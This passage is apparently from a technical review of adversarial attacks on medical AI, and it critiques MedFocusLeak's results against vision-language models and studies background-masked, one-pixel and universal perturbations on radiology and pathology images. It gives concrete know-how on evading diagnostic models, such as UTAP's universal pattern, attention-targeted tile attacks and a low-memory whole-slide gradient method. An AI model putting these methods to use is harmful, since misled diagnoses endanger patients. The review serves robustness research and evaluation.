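These scores are a judge's ratings, not success rates. The judge was told to give 0.7 or above only for a meaningful change in a diagnostic detail, 0.4 to 0.6 for an ambiguous or very minor change, and 0.2 to 0.3 for no meaningful change. Only an answer about the wrong kind of scan, or one with unrelated medical information, should score lower. An attack that does nothing could therefore score 0.25, so GPT-5's 0.48 should be compared with that figure, not zero. The 0.48 is also an average, which could come from a mixture of clear successes and complete failures. The judge compared the two answers with each other,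 not with the correct diagnosis, so a change from one wrong answer to another could count as a success.

Ghosh and colleagues used MedCLIP, a medical encoder, to measure how much the images had changed. The average cosine similarity between original and altered images was 0.85. They define a combined score as the geometric mean of misdirection and similarity (the square root of their product), but their main tables contain the plain product. For GPT-5, the published score is 0.41, which is 0.48 × 0.85, whereas the formula would give 0.64. Most entries in an appendix table on the substitute encoders follow the formula, so readers can't compare the combined scores across tables, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the misdirection scores.

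MedFocusLeak had a higher misdirection score than five earlier attacks on every model, but its margin on GPT-5 is smaller than the paper suggests. Ghosh and colleagues write in the paper that it nearly doubled the best combined score of an earlier attack, which they give as 0.225. The full results on their project page list 0.33 for AttackVLM, so the improvement is about a quarter.

The comparison also can't show that the background is a good place for a perturbation. The earlier attacks can change the whole image, but they use different targets and losses. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can also produce any perturbation that fits into ten background squares under the same limit. With the same loss and enough computation, that attacker should do at least as well on the substitute models. MedFocusLeak's lead must therefore come from its target picture, its attention loss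 or better transfer. Measuring the effect of confining the perturbation would require running MedFocusLeak without the mask, which the paper does not do.

### What happens when parts of the attack change

Removing the attention loss lowered misdirection from 0.74 to 0.55 on QwenVL, from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini and from 0.39 to 0.30 on MedVLM-R1. The squares and ε stayed the same, so the difference can't come from the amount of background. This agrees with the masked-gradient calculation, in which the effect depends on the model's sensitivity to the background as well as on area. Without the attention loss, the scores on Gemini and MedVLM-R1 are in the range the judge's instructions assign to answers with no meaningful change.

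Ghosh and colleagues call the weaker variant in this comparison "Predicted Ablation-1" and give its QwenVL score as 0.585 in the text but 0.55 in the table. They don't explain "predicted". If it means they estimated the values instead of measuring them, the paper's best evidence on sensitivity is much weaker.

The number of squares affects area more directly. Ghosh and colleagues report that the combined score peaked at ten squares on the three models in their plot, and that image similarity fell as they added more. In their test of step size, larger steps kept raising misdirection while lowering similarity, and the combined score peaked in between. Misdirection may likewise have kept rising beyond ten squares, so an attacker who didn't care about similarity might have benefited from adding more. Each extra square is also no larger than the one before it, so the gain in area shrinks as the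 number grows.

Results for smaller ε give an indirect estimate of the effect of a smaller background area, because in the linear approximation, cutting ε to a quarter has the same effect as cutting that area to a quarter.

| ε | QwenVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

If the approximation held, cutting the usable background to a quarter would reduce misdirection on QwenVL from 0.74 to about 0.43. Halving it would remove most of the effect on Gemini, given a baseline of 0.2 to 0.3. These results would support the claim about background, but the changes are much larger than those for which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues verified the approximation, and the attack must also transfer to a model whose gradients it never uses. The table therefore makes a sizeable effect of background area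 plausible, but it is not a measurement of that effect.

The choice of substitute encoders had a larger effect than any of these changes. Without the largest CLIP encoder, misdirection fell to 0.32 on QwenVL, 0.04 on Gemini and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1. The last two scores are below the 0.2 to 0.3 that the judge's instructions specify for an unchanged answer, which is what a failed attack should produce. Either the weaker attack made the models write about the wrong kind of scan, or the judge scored unchanged answers lower than instructed. Scoring answers to unaltered images would have shown which explanation was right.

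Another comparison tests the image and text parts of the method separately. The image-only variant scored 0.47 on QwenVL and the text-only variant 0.62, compared with 0.74 for both together. The text-only variant must have altered pixels too, because its image similarity was 0.81. "Image-only" and "text-only" therefore probably refer to how the software built the target picture. If so, the false findings written on the target contribute more than the adjustments to its pixels, and the comparison does not directly measure how much background the attack needs.

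### Results by type of image

Ghosh and colleagues also report misdirection separately for six image types. If background area limited the attack, misdirection should be higher for types with more background.

| Type of image | InternVL | QwenVL | BioMedLlama | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin) | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
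| Mammography | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 (predicted) | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.45 (predicted) |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The scores on GPT-5 range only from 0.45 to 0.51. A mammogram often has a wide black field beside the breast, while skin usually fills a dermoscopy image, yet their scores differ by just 0.02. This doesn't refute the claim, because Ghosh and colleagues count normal skin around a mole as background, so both types of image could have plenty of room for ten squares.

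The paper doesn't report how much of each image type is background, or how the software specified what MedSAM should outline. MedSAM normally needs a box around the structure of interest. A box around a single nodule would leave nearly the whole radiograph as background, while a box around both lungs would leave much less. Dong and colleagues write that the regions that matter for a diagnosis usually occupy only a few pixels of a medical image. If that also holds for these six types, they all have large backgrounds, and the table can't show what happens when background is scarce. The six types don't include pathology images, on which Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker.

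The tables give MedFocusLeak an image similarity of 0.85 for all six types, so similarity doesn't help to compare the altered area between types. Differences in similarity might have hinted at differences in area, because altering more squares lowers it. Either the attack changed all six types by nearly the same amount or the tables repeat one overall average.

Comparing models is more informative, because all six received images with the same background. InternVL was most vulnerable on mammograms, with a score of 0.87. BioMedLlama was least vulnerable on them, with 0.29, although its score on MRI was 0.93. The earlier attacks also did badly against BioMedLlama on mammograms, scoring between 0.03 and 0.22. Area can't explain opposite results on the same type of image, so the cause must be some property of the models, perhaps how well each can read an unaltered mammogram.

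The small differences on GPT-5 may also be partly due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many images of each type it used. If it used about 167 of each, an even split, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, the difference between two types would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is half the whole range on GPT-5.

The headings of two ultrasound columns include the word "predicted", again without explanation. The overall scores for BioMedLlama and GPT-5 match the averages of all six types, so the main results include these columns. Leaving them out would raise BioMedLlama's average only from 0.68 to 0.69 and leave GPT-5's at 0.48 after rounding. However, a comparison between types depends on these columns, because one of them contains GPT-5's lowest score.

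Ghosh and colleagues also had the models classify 100 chest X-rays, and MedFocusLeak changed BioMedLlama's answer to a wrong class in more than 90% of cases. This outcome doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, so it is harder to attribute the main result to a lenient judge. But the test covered only one type of image, so it reveals little about the effect of background area. Clinicians' ratings and tests of defences also suggest the effect is real, but neither varied the background.

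### The same attack with and without a mask

*Reversible adversarial examples for medical images based on region selection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison missing from MedFocusLeak, using greyscale lung images. The method is intended to protect images that a hospital sends over a network. The hospital would perturb them first, so that unauthorised software would misread them while doctors could still use them. Authorised recipients could remove the perturbation and restore the original exactly.

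A segmentation network first produces a mask of the region of interest. A second network, the generator, produces a perturbation for each image, and the mask removes any part that falls inside that region. The generator learns by attacking a known classifier, so this is a white-box attack. Its main loss pushes the image towards the most probable wrong class, while other terms keep the altered image close to the original. A third network learns to distinguish altered images from originals, which trains the generator to make them look alike.

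Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 that sorted lung images into three classes with 96.7% accuracy. They trained the generator on 8,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and tested it on 700 others. Confining the perturbation with the mask lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 97.86% to 96.28%, a difference of about 11 test images.

However, both rates are so close to the maximum that a moderate loss of attack strength would not show. The result with the mask almost matches the one Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for a budget of 8/255, which was probably the budget here too. Their results at smaller budgets suggest that confining the perturbation to the background can weaken the attack much more.

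| ε | Whole image, FGSM | Whole image, BIM | Outside the region of interest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 77.6% | 95.6% | 38.9% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 100% | 54.2% |
| 4/255 | 99.1% | 100% | 90.1% |
| 8/255 | 95.7% | 100% | 96.2% |

The confined attack needed a budget of 8/255 to match what BIM achieved with 1/255 on the whole image. Part of this gap comes from the methods, since BIM computes a new perturbation for each image in ten steps, whereas the generator produces one in a single pass and also has to keep the image looking natural. Zhang and colleagues did not run the generator without a mask at the smaller budgets, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from confinement.

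They don't report how much of each image lay outside the region of interest either, but their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the mean squared change per pixel on a logarithmic scale, implies a lower limit. At 8/255 the average ratio was 31.83 dB, equivalent to a mean squared change of about 42.7. No pixel could change by more than 8, or 64 when squared, so at least 42.7/64 of the pixels, or two-thirds, must have changed on average. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed when it can alter most of the image, but doesn't test attacks confined to a small background.

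The reversible images are less suitable as evidence. So that the original can be restored, the software compresses the perturbation and hides it in the image by shifting some pixel values by one. It selects these pixels by brightness, regardless of the mask, so it can also alter the region of interest. Hiding the perturbation this way lowered the success rate at 8/255 from 96.17% to 89.27%.

The background attack transferred about as poorly as the others to a model with a different architecture. Against VGG16, another standard classifier, it succeeded on 14.14% of images, compared with 14.16% for FGSM and 9.73% for BIM, which both perturb the whole image. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since VGG16 misclassified 5.5% of images without any attack. MedFocusLeak scored much higher on unknown models, but it was tested on different models and with a different measure. Its scores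 still fit the idea that matching the features of several encoders helps a perturbation transfer.

Three radiologists also looked at images from Zhang and colleagues' attack. Their accuracy was 100% with the mask and 94.25% without it. These figures cover only images on which all the radiologists felt able to decide, and Zhang and colleagues had removed originals where the radiologists disagreed with the dataset's labels. The result supports the practical reason for confining the perturbation to the background, which is to preserve the part of the image that a doctor needs.

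### Why a classifier responds to the background

Attacks confined to the background can work only if the model uses information from outside the lesion. Zhang and colleagues produced heat maps of the areas that most influenced their classifier and found that these areas lay partly outside the region of interest as well as within it. Relying on the background is a weakness even without an attacker, and it also means that the model's output has a gradient with respect to background pixels, which an attacker can follow.

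The background may nevertheless be less sensitive than the anatomy. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an attack on a chest X-ray classifier with ε = 0.021, or about 5/255, that could alter any part of the image. When the researchers amplified the perturbation tenfold, they saw structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions. The paper attributes the disrupted diagnosis of COVID-19 to this concentration, but the researchers only inspected example images visually and did not measure the effect inside and outside those regions. If the pattern is general, perturbing an area of lung helps an attacker more than perturbing an equal area of empty background, so the, background's size alone overstates its usefulness to an attacker.

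By this reasoning, an attack on a pathology slide could be easier or harder depending on whether the background is bare glass or normal tissue. Bare glass may influence a diagnosis as little as a black border does, but normal tissue contains the same kinds of structures that the model uses to detect cancer, so the gradient there may be much steeper.

### Scattered patches on pathology tiles

An attack on lymph-node tiles comes closer to pathology, although it isn't confined to the background. In *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024) spread patches the size and shape of cells over each tile. Pixels in a patch could take any colour within the image's range, so the attack limits the altered area and the colours rather than the change per pixel. They started with pink patches and optimised them all together to make a ResNet50 classify a tile as free of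 metastasis.

The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 96.28%, measured on the training images, to 69.0%. The model reached only 89.35% on 2,000 validation images before any attack, and Kumar and colleagues don't report its accuracy on these images under attack, so the drop may differ on new tiles. They also don't report what share of the tile the patches cover, which is needed to compare this attack with background attacks.

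Even so, the design avoids a problem that MedFocusLeak would face on pathology tiles, where the fragmented background leaves little room for large squares. An attacker could confine cell-shaped patches to gaps or the spaces between tumour cells, though the total area available would still limit the attack.

### Newer models and attacks with queries

MedFocusLeak's six target models all date from 2025 or earlier, and its scores on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not carry over to their successors. A newer model could resist the attack because its encoder shares fewer features with CLIP, or because its developer trained it on perturbed images. Neither reason involves background area, so a lower score on a newer model would not by itself support the claim.

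Attacks based on the target's own responses would depend less on the choice of substitute models. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* assumes an attacker who can submit images and read the scores the model assigns to possible next words. By comparing scores for slightly different images, the attacker can estimate which changes increase the error without seeing the model's parameters. With a background mask added, this method could test background attacks on current models if the service reveals those scores. The results would show how much the tested model responds to the image background, whereas MedFocusLeak's results also depend on how closely that model resembles CLIP.

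### An experiment that varies the background

Testing the claim properly requires one set of images in which only the amount of usable background changes. Researchers could start with images that have large backgrounds and expert-drawn lesion outlines. They would let the attacker alter background covering 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the image, with each larger mask containing all the smaller ones. The false diagnosis, ε, number of steps, substitute encoders and prompt would stay the same. Since every image would appear in every condition, differences between patients or types of scan could not be mistaken for an effect of area.

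Cropping the images more tightly around the lesion would match the claim's wording more closely, because it reduces the background itself. But after resizing, the lesion would fill more of the encoder's input and might be easier to recognise, which could itself reduce the attack's success. Masks avoid this problem, and cropping could serve as a secondary test.

The masks should cover bare glass or empty field in one series and normal tissue in another, at equal area. If the two curves differ, sensitivity matters as well as area. A further series could divide a constant area into one, ten or a hundred pieces, to show whether pathology tiles are difficult because they have little background or because the background is fragmented. For each mask, the researchers should record the summed gradient on the substitute models to check the calculation's prediction directly.

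Three controls would help interpret the results. Submitting each unaltered image twice would show how often the answer changes without an attack. Adding random noise of the same magnitude within the same mask would show how much of the effect depends on computing the perturbation. Attacking the whole image with the same loss would give an upper limit on the effect. The study should use clinicians or a fixed list of answer options to determine whether the diagnosis is wrong, and should report this separately from image similarity, so that an attack that changes the diagnosis isn't counted as a failure because the perturbation is visible.

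A study with separate groups would need about 385 images per condition to detect a drop in success from 50% to 40% with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. Using the same images in every condition usually reduces this number. If the calculation is right, doubling the area at 8/255 should have about the same effect as using 16/255 over the original area. If success stops rising beyond some area, the claim would apply only to images with less background than that. For example, if success levels off once background makes up 5% of the image, most radiographs would be unprotected, but if it keeps rising up to 40%, tightly cropped images would have a real advantage.

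Kumar and colleagues describe lymph-node tiles that could extend the experiment to pathology. Each tile is 64 by 64 pixels, but only the central 32 by 32 determine the label, so three-quarters of the tile lies outside the labelled area. An attacker could alter a ring around the centre, using a wider ring in each successive condition. The test should use tiles without tumour in the ring, because tumour there could reasonably count as evidence of tumour in the centre.

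## Experiments on pathology tiles filled with tissue

A tile from the interior of the tissue contains little empty background, so an attacker who may alter only background can change little of it. Most attacks on pathology models change the tissue itself, and experiments since 2020 show that very small changes can work.

### The first attacks on tumour tiles

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise tumour in breast tissue. ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network, which builds its features by sliding filters over neighbouring pixels. Each of the 2,035 tiles measured 224 by 224 pixels and covered about 56 µm of tissue. A tile counted as positive if it had at least five tumour cells and negative if it had none. The network classified 89% of tiles correctly in cross-validation.

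Foote and colleagues attacked one tile at a time with PGD and changed the model's answer on every tile, even when no pixel value could move by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is the smallest change that can alter a stored value after rounding. In another test, they changed only a limited share of pixels, choosing those with the largest gradients, and found that altering 20% was enough to fool the model consistently. They did not record whether those pixels lay on cells or in the gaps between them, so the test does not directly show how much the model's sensitivity depended on tissue.

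A single universal pattern, computed from positive training tiles, was also added to 376 positive test tiles that the model had classified correctly. It made the model miss the tumour in 319 of them (84.8%). The pattern covers cells and gaps alike, so the attacker needs neither background nor a segmentation model to locate background. Maps of the most influential pixels showed them shifting away from the tumour cells.

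The universal attack's task was easier than it may appear from the percentage, because the attack only had to push tiles from "tumour" to "no tumour". Foote and colleagues did not test whether one pattern could also produce false alarms. They did not report ε for the pattern or compare its effect with that of random noise. The network was also trained on a small set of tiles, and they note that sensitivity to weak perturbations can be a sign of overfitting.

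### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A year later, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) published a larger study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet50, with a vision transformer, which cuts each tile into small squares and uses attention to relate them to each other. The main task was to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes. They trained the models on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from another hospital.

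The software cut the slides into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and discarded tiles with few sharp edges. This removed bare glass and blurred areas, so the attacked tiles were mostly tissue. The software then drew 100 tiles at random from each slide and averaged the model's predictions for them (mean pooling) to get the slide's result.

The researchers attacked the test images with PGD at three strengths and measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). An AUROC of 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one, 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

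| Model, kidney cancer | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

On the harder task of sorting stomach cancers into two subtypes, ResNet50's score fell from 0.782 to 0.380, then 0.029 and finally 0.000. Averaging 100 predictions gave no protection, as expected from the mean-pooling calculation when an attacker can alter every tile.

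It is less clear how many tiles an attacker would have to alter. Yao cites the preprint of this study for the finding that a successful attack on a slide requires perturbing "a significant proportion of tiles", but neither Yao nor the main text of the published article gives a number. The proportion would be large if the model averages probabilities across tiles. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 tiles, and an attack lowers this to zero on the altered ones, the attacker would have to alter 45 tiles to bring the average below one half. If the model started at 0.6, 17 would be enough.

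Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are inherently robust and recommend them for clinical products. The measured advantage over ResNet50 is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in their abstract. In a separate test on 450 kidney tiles at ε = 0.0015, PGD succeeded on 50.2% of tiles with ResNet50 and 14.4% with the transformer, a factor of 3.5. At the lowest attack strength, the factor was 6.5. Adversarial training made more difference than the choice of network, since the adversarially trained ResNet50 withstood the strongest attack in the table better than either transformer did. Dual batch normalisation, a variant of that training, brought no further gain.

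Their proposed explanation fits the first-order formula, since gradients were consistently smaller in the transformer than in ResNet50. Small gradients can also make a gradient-based attack fail on a model that is still vulnerable. But the Square attack, which tries square-shaped changes without using gradients, also succeeded less often on the transformer (3.1% of tiles, compared with 24.0% on ResNet50).

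A greater problem is the choice of attack strengths. If ε refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, 0.0015 is about 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so saving the altered tile would round the perturbation away, and an attacker would have to add it after the software had opened the file. The next strength tested was 0.1, or about 25 on the same scale. At that strength, PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles with ResNet50 and 60.9% with the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. The study has no results for strengths between these two, where most realistic attacks lie.

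Even the figures at 0.1 should be read with caution. AutoAttack combines PGD with two other methods, so it should do at least as well as PGD alone, but its success rate on ResNet50 was only 54.9%. The success rates for the two attacks may differ in how they count tiles that the model misclassified before any attack.

### Changing a single pixel

Other researchers reduced the altered area to one pixel. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* would be a natural place to look for how common such attacks are in medicine; 

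that 2026 review cites work on breast ultrasound as well as on pathology. The pathology experiments used breast tissue tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel was 0.024% of the image. The target was a publicly available detector from IBM that estimates the probability that a tile shows mitosis, or cell division, which pathologists count to judge how fast a tumour is growing.

The attacker in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) sees only the detector's score for each submitted image. The attack worked but often produced bright yellow pixels that were easy to spot. In *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen therefore added a penalty for colours that differ from the average of the eight neighbouring pixels.

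Their search starts with 1,500 candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour. It mixes the better ones to produce new candidates and repeats this up to 20 times, which can take about 30,000 queries for one tile. For tiles with mitosis, it minimises

0.6 × (detector's score) + 0.4 × (colour difference).

The attack on 1,771 tiles with mitosis lowered the mean score from 0.97 to 0.78, but the median only from 0.98 to 0.94. A tenth of the tiles ended at about 0.12 or lower, and a fifth at 0.67 or lower. If the cut-off is 0.5, the attack succeeded on between 10% and 20% of these tiles. The attack in the other direction failed on all 2,849 normal tiles, where the highest score after the attack was 0.43.

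Before the attack, every tile with mitosis scored at least 0.90 and every normal tile scored at most 0.09. The experiment therefore left out uncertain cases, on which an attacker would probably do better. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that false alarms were harder to produce because normal tiles are generally lighter in colour. It also seems plausible that one pixel can disturb the outline of a dividing cell more easily than it can imitate a whole cell.

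A one-pixel attack can change its pixel by almost any amount, but the total change to the tile is small. Changing all three colour values of one pixel by 100 adds up to 300, whereas a perturbation of 4/255 over the whole tile adds up to about 49,000. The low success rate is therefore unsurprising. The successes show that in a few tiles the detector's output depends heavily on a single pixel.

### One pattern for every tile

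Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive tile experiments, attacking seven pathology foundation models, all vision transformers. Their pattern, which they call UTAP (universal and transferable adversarial perturbation), measures 224 by 224 pixels, and none of its values exceeds 20 on a scale from 0 to 255.

They computed the pattern with PGD from 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes, which include tumour, fat, smooth muscle and background. The pattern starts at zero. At each step, the software adds it to five tiles and adjusts it to make the encoder's features less similar to those of the original tiles. As in the attacks of Liu and colleagues, the calculation doesn't use diagnoses.

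Two further measures help the pattern work on other encoders. At each step, the software applies only a random half of the pattern, in squares of 14 by 14 pixels. It also ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention calculation, because attention patterns differ between models. Leaving out both measures made the attack stronger on the encoder used to compute it and weaker on the others. The computation took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and using all 100,000 tiles instead of 900 brought no significant improvement.

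Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features from unaltered tiles. They then added the pattern to tiles from 50 patients whose tissue they had not used before. Accuracy with UNI2-h, the encoder used to compute the pattern, fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, about what guessing among nine classes would give. The pattern also transferred to encoders they had not used to compute it, lowering accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath.

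Random noise with the same limit of 20 had a negligible effect on all the models. However, the noise was somewhat smaller on average than UTAP, because Wang and colleagues drew it uniformly from −20 to 20, whereas many of UTAP's values lie at the limits. A pattern with every value at a limit has three times the mean squared change of such noise. Random noise with values of only −20 and 20 would have been a stricter control, though the difference in size probably doesn't explain such a large gap in accuracy.

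Wang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the tissue in advance, again with UNI2-h.

| What the attacker knows | Pattern | Accuracy on tiles used to compute it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact tile | One for each tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| The tissue class | One for each class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| Neither | One for all tiles | 14.10% | 12.27% |

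A pattern made for one tile has almost no effect on others, while the universal pattern works as well on new tiles as on those used to compute it. An attacker can therefore do almost as much damage without a copy of the patient's slide. The universal pattern also worked on other collections of tissue. On six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, it lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

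Attack strengths differ widely between studies, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that vision transformers are robust. UTAP's limit of 20/255 is about 52 times the highest strength at which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found a clear advantage for transformers, and close to the strength at which that advantage had nearly vanished. Convolutional networks don't offer much protection at this strength either. UTAP also transferred to two of them, reducing KimiaNet's accuracy on a collection of lung and colon tiles from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO's from 83.14% to 20.01%.

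### False nuclei

When its contrast is enhanced, UTAP shows many small dark structures that resemble scattered cell nuclei. They emerged on their own as the software adjusted the pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute them to what the encoders have learned. Every pathology encoder has to respond strongly to nuclei, because their shape and density are central to most diagnoses in stained tissue. Faint false nuclei, repeated in the same places on every tile, would then compete with the real ones and distort the features.

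This could explain why one pattern works on many encoders, since the slides used to train them differ but all contain nuclei. But the pattern also has a visible grid, which follows the 14 by 14 pixel squares that the transformers cut each tile into. At 0.5 µm per pixel, each square is 7 µm wide, about the size of a small nucleus, so the two features are hard to tell apart by size alone.

The transfer to convolutional networks supports the nuclei explanation, because those networks don't divide a tile into the same squares. A more direct test would add faint artificial nuclei to tiles without computing an attack, then shift UTAP by half a square. If the artificial nuclei lowered accuracy and the shift made little difference, the explanation would be much better supported.

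False nuclei matter to the claim about background because an attacker can put them anywhere, over real cells or in empty space. Pixel values in pale areas can hardly rise, but this doesn't limit false nuclei because they are dark and lower those values instead.

### Why smooth muscle resisted

The attack was less effective on smooth muscle than on the other tissue classes. Fat, which is mostly empty space, was more vulnerable. At first sight, this supports the claim that images with little background are harder to attack, since smooth muscle tiles have hardly any gaps.

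Wang and colleagues instead attribute muscle's resistance to its texture. Smooth muscle is dense, pink and uniform, and they argue that a fine-grained pattern does not easily disrupt the encoder's representation of it. Fat and muscle differ in both texture and share of background, so comparing them can't show which matters. Lymphocyte and tumour tiles help separate the two factors. They are usually packed with cells, leaving little empty space, but their texture varies strongly, and they too were more vulnerable than muscle. Having little background is therefore not enough to make a tile resistant.

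Texture also doesn't explain everything. The empty interior of a fat cell is even more uniform than muscle, yet it gave fat tiles no comparable protection. False nuclei may affect the encoder more where there are few real structures. If so, empty space would make a tile easier to attack for that reason, not because an attacker needs somewhere to hide the pattern.

The classifier could also have made smooth muscle appear more resistant than other tissues. Under attack, the features of different tissues collapsed into a tight cluster. If that cluster lay on the muscle side of the classifier's boundaries, many attacked tiles would be labeled "smooth muscle" regardless of their tissue, and muscle tiles would appear resistant only because that label was correct for them. Wang and colleagues report that the attack spread probability fairly evenly over the wrong classes and that muscle resisted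 across the models, which makes this explanation less likely. Counting how often the model gave each label to attacked tiles of the other classes would show whether this happened.

A better test of how the share of background affects an attack would compare tiles within one class. Fat tiles vary in how much of their area is empty, as do tiles of glandular tissue. Researchers could measure empty space and local contrast in each tile and estimate the effect of one while holding the other constant. They could also apply UTAP only to the gaps, only to the tissue, or to random areas of the same size. If a pattern in the gaps worked better than one of equal area on tissue, background would matter as a target. The collection's tiles of plain background would be the extreme case.

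### What an attacker gains by sparing the tissue

Scarce background limits only an attacker who must leave the tissue untouched. UTAP and the attacks of Foote and colleagues and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues can change tissue pixels, as can the attack of Liu and colleagues, who added noise to just 0.1% of a slide's tiles. Whether this limit matters in practice therefore depends on why an attacker would leave the tissue untouched.

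The usual reason is to preserve the evidence a doctor needs, as in Zhang and colleagues' lung images. An attacker who wants the doctor to notice nothing might accept a weaker attack to preserve it.

On pathology tiles the gain is doubtful, because changes to tissue can be just as hard to see. The one-grey-level change that sufficed for Foote and colleagues' attack is far too small to alter the appearance of a nucleus, and the one pathologist they tested recognised tumour as well in altered tiles as in the originals. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed a doctor three tiles at 50 attack strengths each. The doctor began to notice noise at an ε of about 0.13 (roughly 33/255) for attacks on the transformer and 0.19 (roughly 48/255) for attacks on ResNet50. A test with one observer and three tiles is too small to establish a general threshold, but both figures are more than 80 times the strongest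 attack in their main comparison.

UTAP's perturbation is closer to the limit of what people can see. Wang and colleagues describe the altered colorectal tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" in tumour images from The Cancer Genome Atlas. An attacker using a perturbation this strong might have some reason to leave the tissue unaltered, although the pattern could be more conspicuous on smooth bare glass.

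Leaving the tissue unchanged can also weaken the attack considerably, as Zhang and colleagues' results at small perturbation budgets suggest. An attacker who can fool a pathology model with an invisible change to tissue has little reason to accept a weaker attack.

The restriction makes more sense when the change is large enough to mislead a person. A coloured patch or an artificial cell placed on a tumour could alter the pathologist's own diagnosis or reveal the attack, whereas on empty glass it might pass for dirt. The restriction could also help an attacker if the hospital checks only the diagnostic region for tampering. In both cases, if the tile had no gaps, the attacker would have to look for normal tissue or bare glass elsewhere on the slide.

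## Experiments on whole slides

Whole-slide images could be harder to attack than smaller images in four ways. An attack may take more memory and computing time. The attacker may need access to more of the software. Thousands of unaltered tiles may dilute the effect of an altered one. The attacker may also have to change a larger share of the image. These obstacles are largely independent. For example, an attack can take hours to compute and still alter only one tile in a thousand.

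### Memory and computing time

Software computes a gradient by working backwards through the intermediate results of every layer, which it has to keep in memory. Yao considers this infeasible for an entire slide, because the encoder runs once for each of thousands of tiles. But an attacker doesn't have to store everything at once. The gradient at tile i is the product of two factors,

∂L/∂xᵢ = ∂L/∂fᵢ × ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ,

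where fᵢ stands for the tile's features. The software can encode all the tiles, keep only their features and work back through the aggregator to get the first factor for every tile. It can then run the encoder again on one tile at a time to get the second. The result is exact, and the encoder never needs more memory than it would for a single tile. *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related separation, which makes it possible to train an encoder and an aggregator together on one graphics card.

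Computing time is harder to avoid. A 20-step attack on all 13,255 tiles of an average slide in Yao's data would require about 265,000 forward-and-backward passes through the encoder, compared with 20 for a radiograph. At an assumed 100 tiles per second, the attack would take about 44 minutes per slide, slow but practical for an attacker targeting one patient.

An attacker who alters only a few tiles avoids most of this work, because the features of the other tiles don't change. Liu and colleagues report that a 20-step attack on one tile per slide took 0.54 hours for the smallest of their three models and 9.33 hours for the slowest. If each figure covers one pass over their 300 slides, the attack took between 6 seconds and 2 minutes per slide. These times probably exclude the initial encoding, since experiments that had to repeat it took 10 to 60 hours. Liu and colleagues also capped slides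 at 7,000 tiles to keep the computation manageable.

### Twenty tiles out of thirteen thousand

Yao attacked CLAM, which combines a ResNet50 encoder with an attention aggregator. CLAM's developers had trained the model to distinguish two types of lung cancer, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The attack applies one FGSM step to the tiles with the highest attention weights. Changing pixel values by about 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, in fewer than 20 tiles per slide, made the classifier much less accurate.

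Yao shows the accuracies only in charts and doesn't compare the chosen tiles with random ones, so the benefit of choosing them is uncertain. The attention formula suggests that it is large. If an attack changes one tile's features by a small Δfᵢ and its attention score by a small Δeᵢ, the slide's features move by approximately

Δz ≈ aᵢ × (Δfᵢ + Δeᵢ × (fᵢ − z)).

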